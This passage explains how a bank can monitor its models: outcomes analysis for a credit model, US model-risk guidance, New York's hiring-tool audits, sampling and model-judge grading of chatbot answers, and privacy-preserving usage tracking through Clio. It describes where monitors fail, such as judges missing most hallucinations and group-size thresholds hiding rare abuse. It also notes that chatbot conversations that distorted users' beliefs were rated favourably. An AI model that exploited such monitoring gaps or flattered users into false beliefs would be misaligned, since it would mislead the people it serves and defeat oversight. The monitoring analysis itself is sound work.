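The bank has to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments to find out whether the model is still accurate, which regulators call outcomes analysis. The model predicts default within a year, so the final result for a loan made in January 2027 is not available until January 2028.

Suppose the second scenario, in which the medium band becomes riskier, begins on 1 January 2027. At the end of January 2028, the bank has complete results for the first month's loans, which produced 70 defaults instead of the predicted 55. Chance alone typically moves such a total by about 7, so the excess is suspicious but not conclusive. The evidence is clearer in the medium band, which had 30 defaults instead of 15, because chance typically moves that figure by only about 4. The bank should therefore compare outcomes band by band as well as in total.

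By then, the lender has made another 12,000 loans using the same faulty predictions, and it can expect about 180 more defaults among them than the model forecast. Checking completed loans daily would hardly have helped, because there were no results to check until January 2028.

A smaller lender has to wait longer. If it makes 500 loans a year in the same mix, 150 fall into the medium band. It would need roughly a year's loans before 15 defaults stood out clearly from the predicted seven or eight. The last of those loans would not be a year old until the end of 2028, two years after the change.

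Lenders can shorten the wait by tracking early signs of trouble, such as a missed first payment or an account that is 30 days behind after three months. They have to compare loans of the same age, since older loans have had more time to fall behind. Early arrears are also only a stand-in for default. If the bank starts offering payment holidays to struggling customers, arrears will fall even if just as many of those customers eventually default.

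The bank never sees whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid, so an outcomes analysis covers only the people the model accepted. A model that started rejecting too many self-employed applicants, for example, could still look excellent, because those it accepted would repay. The bank could test for this by lending to a small random share of applicants just below its cut-off, though it would lose money on some of those loans.

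### Recalibrating, rebuilding or withdrawing the model

When results cross a threshold, the right fix depends on what has failed. A credit model has to rank applicants correctly by risk and assign the right default rate to each score. Analysts often measure ranking with the AUC, the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. To check the default rates, known as calibration, they compare predicted and actual rates in each score band.

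In the bank's second scenario, the medium band defaults at 10%, which is still between the low band's 2% and the high band's 15%. Because the bands remain in order, the bank can recalibrate the model by raising the medium band's predicted rate from 5% to 10%, and adjust its interest rates or cut-off. If the medium band defaulted at 20%, it would be riskier than the high-risk band. Adjusting individual scores without changing their order could not fix this, so the bank would have to rebuild the model with new data or different inputs.

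Because outcomes arrive late, recalibration relies on default rates for loans made a year or more earlier. The bank may therefore correct the model for conditions that have already passed. While it waits for better data, it can add what the Federal Reserve guidance calls an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output, such as assuming that 8% of loans in the medium band will default. If it can't trust the order of the scores at all, it can withdraw the model and let staff decide, or return to an older version.

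These checks work even for a model the bank has bought. A vendor may refuse to disclose its code or training data, but the bank can still compare the scores with its own customers' repayments. The guidance recommends that banks do this and learn as much as they can about the model's design.

### US bank guidance on how often to check

US bank regulators used to call on banks to review or validate each model "at least annually", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). That interval came from SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011.

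The guidance was never formally binding, but it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", so a bank could not be sure that examiners would treat it as optional. It also did not make clear how much work a yearly review involved. In 2025 the OCC clarified that the guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year, according to a footnote in its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

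On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2, which sets no interval. The frequency of monitoring reports now depends on the nature of the model, the availability of new data or methods, and the model's materiality. Materiality combines the model's exposure, meaning how much its output matters to the bank's decisions, with its purpose. The loan model would rank high on both because it affects a large portfolio and is used to manage a financial risk. A model that forecasts how much cash a branch's machines need would rank lower. A bank may need to do little more with a model it considers immaterial than list it, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

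The new guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It "does not set forth enforceable standards", and a bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

There is a good case for dropping the yearly interval. A yearly review is too slow to catch a broken data feed, which a bank can find in a day, and may be more than a minor model needs. But examiners can easily check whether a review happened on time, whereas they have to understand the model to challenge a bank's judgement of its materiality. Sullivan & Cromwell expects the change to reduce the compliance burden and advises banks to keep protections in proportion to their risks. The result will depend on whether banks move effort towards their riskiest models or simply do less overall.

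The guidance still calls for some independent checking through "effective challenge", a critical analysis by experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed. A bank's internal auditors would generally check whether the people responsible for that analysis do it properly, rather than repeat it themselves.

SR 26-2 covers traditional models, including those that use machine learning, but excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The bank's general risk management would therefore cover its chatbot and IT agent. The three agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), from the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

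By June, examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). On 4 November the OCC issued a framework for its own examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is a new official name for AI that the agency adopted after an executive order, and does not refer only to systems more capable than people.

In this framework, the OCC (2026) keeps SR 26-2 for traditional models and focuses on generative systems and agents. Examiners may judge risk by the possible consequences, the system's authority and human oversight. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore be rated riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Monitoring may cover rare but harmful events as well as average performance. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super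 Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework therefore does not restore a minimum frequency of checks for any of the bank's three systems.

### New York City's annual audit of hiring tools

In New York City, by contrast, Local Law 144 has barred employers since July 2023 from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), so its experience is the best available test of a fixed annual audit.

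The audit consists mainly of calculating impact ratios. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. The calculation also does not show whether the tool picks people who can do the job.

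For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the shares of each group that score above the median. This comparison can miss disparities in who the employer actually selects. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33.

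Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 of these employers that had open jobs in the city at the time, the students found 14 audit reports (5%) and 12 notices (4%), according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

These figures don't measure how many employers broke the law, because the law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company that gives the tool's score the same weight as two other factors is exempt. The researchers also suspected that some companies withheld unfavourable audits, because publishing signs of discrimination could attract lawsuits that cost more than the city's fines.

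Yearly reports did not appear consistently either. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports published by early November 2024, which covered 116 audits. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, so a missing successor is not proof of a violation. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, which makes a yearly audit almost useless for detecting drift. Others replaced the previous year's report at the same web address, so readers could no longer compare the two.

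The published audits were often weak. Of the 116, 53% contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, and 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Missing data can change the impact ratio. If the tool in the earlier example had also assessed 20 people of unknown sex, and all 20 were women, the women's selection rate would lie between 40 and 60 out of 120, and their impact ratio between 0.67 and 1. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, where all applicants with missing data belonged to one group. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones. In one kind of audit, the auditor used randomly generated scores that had no connection to real applicants.

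The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers and jobs, which can hide discrimination in a particular job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, examined about 4.2 million applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across all applications, the tools recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants, even after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions that disadvantaged them. A pooled audit could therefore have passed a vendor whose tools failed the four-fifths rule in dozens of jobs. The data end before the city began to enforce its law in July 2023, so they don't show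 how employers responded to enforcement.

The city also did not check the audits carefully. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement of the law "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied largely on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

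The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. It has also gained money and staff under a new commissioner, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement across its work. Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Stricter enforcement could make audits more common and more accurate. But an employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.5 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although it might still face a discrimination claim under other laws.

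## How many outputs of a generative system need to be checked?

A bank eventually learns whether its loan model was right, because borrowers either repay or default, but it learns whether a chatbot's answer was correct only if a person reads it or a computer grades it. How many answers the bank must check depends on its aim. To show that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is wrong, it must check about 3,000 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, however many answers the chatbot gives in total. To catch individual wrong answers, it must check a large share of all answers or know which ones are likely to be wrong.

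Fixed rules are little help with grading. Most of the questions in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) were open-ended and had no reference answer, which made it extremely hard to write a program to assess the replies. Older software compares an answer's wording with that of a good answer, so it may miss an error that changes a single character, such as "the fee is 2%" instead of "the fee is 1%".

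### Estimating the failure rate from a random sample

Suppose the bank's staff pick *n* answers at random, grade them correctly and find no failures. If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the chance of drawing *n* good ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible is the one at which such a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) almost equals −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If *n* random outputs contain no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

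Finding no failures in 1,000 answers puts the chatbot's failure rate below about 0.3%. At 100,000 answers a day, a 0.3% rate would still mean about 300 bad answers daily. If the true number is 100 a day, the bank has a 37% chance of sampling 1,000 answers without finding any of them.

The upper limit on the error rate depends on how many answers staff grade and hardly at all on how many the chatbot gives. If staff graded 1,000 answers and found no errors, that would put the rate below 0.3% even for a chatbot that gives 10 million answers a day. A fixed 1% sample of that chatbot's answers would require staff to grade 100,000 a day, far more than the estimate needs.

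If graders find ten bad answers among 1,000, the bank can estimate a failure rate of 1%, with a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%, or 500 to 1,800 bad answers a day. To halve the width of that interval, staff would have to grade about four times as many answers. Organisations often leave such ranges out. Rao and colleagues report that one participant in NIST's workshops called the recording of uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

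A team that reads 200 answers each morning and finds nothing wrong has shown only that fewer than about 1,500 answers a day are bad. After five mornings without a bad answer, it can pool the 1,000 answers and lower that limit to 300 a day, if the chatbot did not change during the week. The team also has to sample from the whole day, because the first 200 answers after midnight would come from an unusual group of customers.

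### Catching individual failures

A sample that measures the failure rate well can still miss almost every failure. Suppose the chatbot gives *k* bad answers and staff check a random share *f* of all answers. Each bad answer escapes with probability 1 − *f*, and all of them escape with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ

If the chatbot tells 10 customers a day to do something dangerous, such as emailing their password, a 1% sample of the day's answers has a 9.6% chance of including at least one of those 10. For a 95% chance, staff would have to check 26% of all answers, and they would still miss about seven of the 10.

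| Random answers checked per day | Highest plausible number of bad answers after a clean sample | Chance of catching at least one of 10 bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| **200** | 1,500 | 2% |
| **1,000** | 300 | 10% |
| **10,000** | 30 | 65% |
| **30,000** | 10 | 97% |

A sample is more likely to catch a fault that persists. Ten dangerous answers a day add up to 300 in a month, and a 1% sample has a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. Over that month, it will typically catch three and miss 297. The same arithmetic applies to the IT agent's runs, although a run takes longer to read than an answer.

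### Sampling some answers more heavily than others

The bank can do better if it knows where failures are likely. Suppose 5,000 of the day's answers concern mortgage fees, which change often. A random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of them. In a stratified sample, the bank divides the answers into groups and draws from each group separately, for example 500 answers about mortgage fees and 500 others.

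If staff find 20 bad answers in the mortgage group and one among the others, 2.1% of the sample is bad. That figure overstates the chatbot's failure rate because mortgage answers make up half of the sample but only 5% of the traffic. The bank has to weight each group by its true share:

0.05 × 4% + 0.95 × 0.2% = 0.39%

The chatbot gives about 390 bad answers a day, roughly 200 of them about mortgage fees. The estimate of the total is no more precise than one from a plain random sample of 1,000 answers, but the mortgage-fee estimate is more precise because it is based on 500 answers instead of 50.

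In risk-weighted sampling, a computer gives every answer a risk score, and answers with higher scores are more likely to be checked. Suppose the bank checks 10% of the 2,000 riskiest answers and 1% of the other 98,000, which makes 1,180 in all. Each bad answer found in the risky group counts as 10 in the estimate, and each one found elsewhere counts as 100. If staff find 12 bad answers in the risky group and two elsewhere, the estimated total is 12 × 10 + 2 × 100 = 320. A plain random sample of the same size would have caught about four bad answers instead of 14.

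This design serves both aims, but the estimate now depends heavily on a few cases. Finding one more bad answer in the low-risk group would raise the estimated total by 100. Every answer also needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot account for a group that staff never check.

Every day, the social media company Pinterest uses risk-weighted sampling to measure how much of its content breaks its rules (*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, 2026). Human reviewers used to label the samples, and the cost and delay meant that the company measured this infrequently. A language model now labels them about 15 times faster and at less than a tenth of the cost, and its decisions are of comparable quality. Experts review the model's instructions, and the company keeps testing it against answers known to be correct. *Surrogate-Based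 Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (2026) reports that running the model separately for each group in hundreds of simultaneous product experiments would still cost too much.

Customers' complaints are also a skewed sample, but the bank cannot reweight them because it does not know how likely each failure is to produce a complaint. A customer who is wrongly told that early repayment is free may give the answer a thumbs-up. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that Claude users gave a thumbs-up to a larger share of conversations with the potential to distort their beliefs, value judgements or actions than of conversations in general. Ratings were also above average where a conversation appeared to have actually distorted a user's beliefs, but well below average where it appeared to have distorted their judgements or actions. A falling complaint rate could therefore mean that the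 chatbot has improved or that customers find its mistakes more agreeable. Staff should still read complaints to find failures that a small random sample would miss.

### Grading by a model judge

A model judge can grade all 100,000 answers. It receives the customer's question, the chatbot's answer and grading instructions, preferably with the bank's current fee table, and returns a verdict. A judge can also pick the better of two answers, but the bank usually has only one answer to each question. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* warns that grades for single answers may shift when the judge model changes. The bank should therefore use a fixed version of the judge and retest it after every update.

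Judges make two kinds of error, so the bank needs two numbers to describe them. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Staff can estimate both by grading a set of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge's flags then consist of the bad answers it catches plus the good ones it wrongly flags:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

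Solving this for the true failure rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges.

Suppose the bank's judge flags 3% of answers and has a specificity of 0.98 and a sensitivity of 0.90. The true failure rate is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. Of the 3,000 answers flagged in a day, about 1,020 are bad and 1,980 are good. The judge also misses about 110 bad answers. Without the correction, the bank would report more than twice the true number of failures.

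The flags still help staff catch failures. About one in three flagged answers is bad, compared with one in 88 overall, so staff will find errors much faster by reading flagged answers than by reading answers at random.

### How accurate model judges are

An automatic judge can have high overall accuracy and still miss every error. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) reports that, in tests on a mental-health chatbot, one automatic method scored 86% to 90% accuracy but caught no hallucinations (invented statements) because it passed every answer. The GPT models tested as judges missed 90.7% of the hallucinations on one dataset and 98.4% on another. A method that drew on human expertise did much better on F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of flags that were right. It scored 0.717, against 0.169 for the GPT judges.

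Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions and agreed with human raters on 88.3%. But it marked 37.9% as wrong, while the raters marked only 28%. It sometimes failed answers that were consistent with the facts but lacked detail. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.97 and a specificity of 0.85. If the same judge flagged 30% of a new batch, the estimated true error rate after correction would be about 18%.

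On a narrower task, a judge agreed with people about as closely as they agreed with each other. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 language models. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, identified each treatment named in an answer and recorded whether the answer recommended it. Two people independently checked each of 300 answers without seeing the judge's classifications. The sample included extra cases of advice against a treatment and of mixed advice, because these were rare. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.835 between the judge and the people, and 0.837 between the people themselves.

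Judges did far worse when they had to notice what an answer left out. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could identify medical answers that omitted important information, using 540 answers from one dataset and 1,281 from another. Their AUC, the ranking measure introduced for the loan model, was between 0.49 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. A judge set to catch 90% of the incomplete answers flagged so many complete ones that clinicians would still have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers. Even when a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only 24.6% of the time.

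These results have limits. None of the three judges was among the strongest models of late 2026. For the larger dataset, the researchers also used GPT-4.1 to apply the clinicians' written criteria, so the verdicts they treated as correct depended partly on a model's judgment.

The difference between the two medical studies suggests how the bank should word its checks. The question "Does the answer give the fee in the current table?" is about something on the page, like the task in Flathers and colleagues' study. "Does the answer leave out a condition this customer needed to know?" is closer to the task on which the judges failed. The bank should measure sensitivity separately for each question, and staff should check the second kind until a judge has passed a sensitivity test on it.

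### How many human labels the correction needs

The correction depends on accurate estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from human labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify whether points from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then used these rates to correct its classifications of 65,704 pairs.

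The same number of labels would be far too few for the chatbot. If the bank estimated specificity at 91/94, or 0.968, and the judge flagged 3% of answers, the formula would give a failure rate slightly below zero. The judge's false alarms would account for all the flags, so the bank could not tell whether the chatbot was making any mistakes.

Repeated errors also provide less information than separate ones. The study of reviewers accounted for this by grouping all the pairs from one paper when calculating uncertainty. Likewise, 50 wrong answers from one outdated web page are not 50 independent pieces of evidence about the chatbot.

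Since the bank needs human labels anyway, it might do better to estimate the failure rate from those labels alone. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares estimates made with and without a judge, using the same number of human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven judges tested gave a more precise estimate than human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. On an easier benchmark, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge did give a more precise estimate.

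Their analysis also shows that a judge helps most when about half of the answers are good, whereas nearly all of the chatbot's answers are good. Suppose staff label 3,000 random answers and the true failure rate is 1.1%. Human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.6 points for the corrected judge. The judge's margin would be wider even though it had graded all 100,000 answers, because a small error in its estimated specificity applies to almost 99,000 good answers.

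Reusing old labels for a new model can reverse which model appears more accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two language models on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but when one judge's verdicts were corrected with a single set of error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and dividing by such a small number magnifies every error.

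The bank could make the same mistake if it replaced the model behind its chatbot but kept using the judge's old error rates. It might then conclude that a better chatbot was worse. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its error rates differ between models.

### Combining human labels with a judge

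Prediction-powered inference combines human labels with a judge's verdicts. It starts from the failure rate that people found in a random sample, then uses the judge to adjust for the luck of the draw:

estimate = human failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate elsewhere − flagged rate in the sample)

Suppose staff find 14 bad answers in a random sample of 1,000, a rate of 1.4%. The judge flags 3.3% of those answers but only 3.0% of the rest, so the sample probably contains slightly more bad answers than the rest do. Analysts correct for this by subtracting a fraction of the 0.3-point gap, called λ, which they choose to make the estimate as precise as possible. If λ is one-third, the estimate falls from 1.4% to 1.3%. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human figure.

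According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026), the share of human labels that this saves is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. The bank's judge, with its sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.98, has a correlation of about 0.55, so it would save about 30% of the labels. With 3,000 labels, the margin of error would shrink from 0.4 points to about 0.3. The judge therefore helps modestly here, although it was worse than human labels when used with the simple correction.

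Gao and colleagues tested the method on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored in full, so the true difference between any two translation systems was known. They repeatedly hid all but 20 to 200 of the human scores and added automatic scores for 800 other texts. Intervals calculated from one language model's scores alone were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals that combined human and automatic scores contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. In simulations with few labels, however, the usual significance test produced too many false positives.

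Prediction-powered inference also needs fresh labels. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled answers have a different failure rate from the ones under review. The older correction remains valid then, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A bank that labelled 3,000 answers in March could use them in June with the older correction if the judge still made errors at the same rates. For prediction-powered inference, it would have to label a new random sample. *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to several judges, with a single budget that covers both running the judges and collecting human labels. It cites earlier work identifying the shortage of labels as the central problem in monitoring medical AI.

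### Detecting a rise in failures with few labels

Daily testing also makes false alarms likely. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the bank has a 79% chance of at least one in a 30-day month, even if nothing changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines human and machine labels in a test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the operator looks at the results. The paper generally sets that limit at 25%.

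In one experiment, researchers monitored a small language model as it answered questions from several benchmarks. Each step added one human label and 15 machine labels. From step 200 they introduced questions that the model could not answer, and its average error rate since the start crossed the permitted level at step 280. The method that combined human and machine labels raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for human labels alone. With GPT-4.1 supplying the machine labels, the alarm came at about step 450. In a similar test on image recognition, a method without human labels never raised the alarm.

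The saving in human labels was therefore about 6% in the main comparison and 15% with the stronger model. The alarm was delayed partly because the test tracks the average error rate since the start, so the good early answers dilute the later failures. If the bank's team labelled 200 answers each morning, the 220 steps between the crossing and the alarm would take just over a day. But the experiment made the model fail on question after question. A rise from 1% to 2% in the chatbot's wrong answers would take far more labels to detect.

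## How is use tracked without exposing users' conversations?

A bank can't learn from grading single answers who uses its chatbot, for what, or how that changes over time. Suppose 40 new accounts each ask one question about how the bank checks a caller's identity. Every answer is correct and harmless, so they all pass. Only someone who looks at all 40 together would suspect that a fraudster is learning to impersonate customers.

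*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a real pattern of this kind that Anthropic found among users of its model Claude. Many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them. Usage tracking has everyday purposes too. If questions about mortgage fees double in a week, the bank knows to grade more of those answers.

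### Four layers of usage data

The bank can store usage data in four layers, from the least to the most revealing:

| Layer | What the bank stores | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| **Counts and costs** | Account, time, length and cost of each conversation | Surges, heavy users, overspending |
| **Labels** | Topic, language and risk score of each conversation | Changes in what customers ask about |
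| **Summaries** | A sentence or two about a conversation or a group of them | Uses that no existing label covers |
| **Full content** | Every question and answer | What the chatbot told a particular customer |

Even records that leave out the text of a conversation can be sensitive. The label "missed repayments" on a customer's account reveals that the customer may be in financial trouble. Staff can do most routine work with counts and labels, and open full conversations only for a stated reason, such as a complaint or a fraud alert.

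### How Clio summarises conversations

Clio, which Anthropic described in December 2024 and now calls Anthropic Insights, lets analysts study millions of conversations without reading them. It works in six steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wants, and leaves out names and other private details. Ordinary software adds simple facts, such as the number of messages.
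2. **Clustering.** Another model turns each short answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then picks *k* centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups settle.
3. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It needs both minimums because one talkative customer could fill a group alone.
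4. **Summaries.** A stronger model reads a sample of the short answers in each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. **Privacy check.** A model reads the descriptions, and Clio removes any group whose description still contains private information.
6. **Sorting.** Clio arranges thousands of small groups under a few dozen broad headings.

For the bank, the result might be a line such as "Customers ask how to repay a mortgage early", with the number of conversations next to it. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations of average length would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, so the bank could process a day's traffic for about that much.

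### How accurate and private the summaries are

To test accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on known topics. Clio placed 94% of them under the correct heading out of 20, compared with 5% expected from guessing. Its accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about harmful topics. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness, which also made the artificial conversations worse. They found no such weakness on real conversations. People who checked 200 of these judged Clio's summary accurate for 93% of ordinary conversations and 98% of those that safety software had flagged.

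A model checked 5,000 real conversations at three stages for details that could identify a person or a small group. It found such details in about 10% of the raw conversations. The share fell to about 1.5% in the summaries of single conversations and to zero in the descriptions analysts see, which each cover a group of conversations. The model had rated 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. A model that errs 2% of the time cannot measure a rate of 1.5% precisely, but the test examples were deliberately hard, so its error rate on real conversations may be lower.

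Outsiders have since tested the system, with conflicting results. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to attack a set of group descriptions before publishing them. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the specialists could not identify any user but did link one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered private medical details from up to 65% of artificial conversations in their own copy of Clio, and argue that the Imperial audit did not rule out their attack. Anthropic considers such attacks on its real system possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward.

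Clio's protections depend on language models following instructions, so nobody can calculate how much they might leak. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system at Google Research that offers a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. It adds random noise so that including or leaving out any one conversation changes the chance of any published result only within a fixed limit:

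P(result with the conversation) ≤ exp(ε) × P(result without it) + δ

The same limit holds the other way round. The term δ is a very small allowance, and a smaller ε means stricter privacy. If ε is 0.1, one conversation can make a result only about 11% more likely. Urania also restricts what a model can use to describe a group. It picks keywords from a fixed list, counts them with noise added, and gives the summarising model only the most frequent ones.

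This protection removes a lot of detail. At the loosest privacy setting, the summaries covered 72% of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio, but at the strictest they covered only 8%. The number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, the ε values for the separate steps add up to at least 4, which allows one conversation to make a result about 55 times as likely. This is a weak guarantee, even as a worst case. It also applies to each conversation rather than each customer, so a customer who writes to the chatbot every week gets less protection than one who writes once.

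### What the summaries cannot show

A nervous customer and a fraudster can ask the same question about identity checks, so a summary of the question cannot show what the person intended. Neither the summaries nor the logs record what the person did afterwards.

A minimum group size hides rare cases by design. If the bank required at least 50 conversations per group, ten dangerous answers a day would never form their own group in a daily run. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

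When Anthropic looks for abuse, it therefore skips the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and staff can trace the results to individual accounts. Only a small number of authorised employees may see these results, and the company does not ban anyone automatically based on a group summary. Clio's privacy results thus apply to its research use, not to these safety runs. A bank looking for the fraudster behind the 40 accounts would face the same choice, because it could not work out which accounts to block from an anonymous summary.

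Group sizes are also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Anthropic warns in its appendix that the descriptions tend to make conversations sound worse than they are, so ordinary legal guidance may become "uncredentialed legal advice". If an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation, the model will find a fault in every one unless it can answer "nothing". Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover several topics but are placed in only one group. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories for counting and free descriptions for understanding what each category contains. It also warns that the published accuracy figures apply to topics, not to judgements about the model's behaviour or the user's feelings.

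Three outside research groups ran into these problems in spring 2026, when each studied about 250,000 conversations through the system. The Stanford University group found that people handed over consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations. But a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) says these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there failed on Claude's traffic, which is less casual. The bank could catch such errors by having a few authorised staff compare a small random sample of conversations with their labels.

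### Data protection law and the laboratories' retention periods

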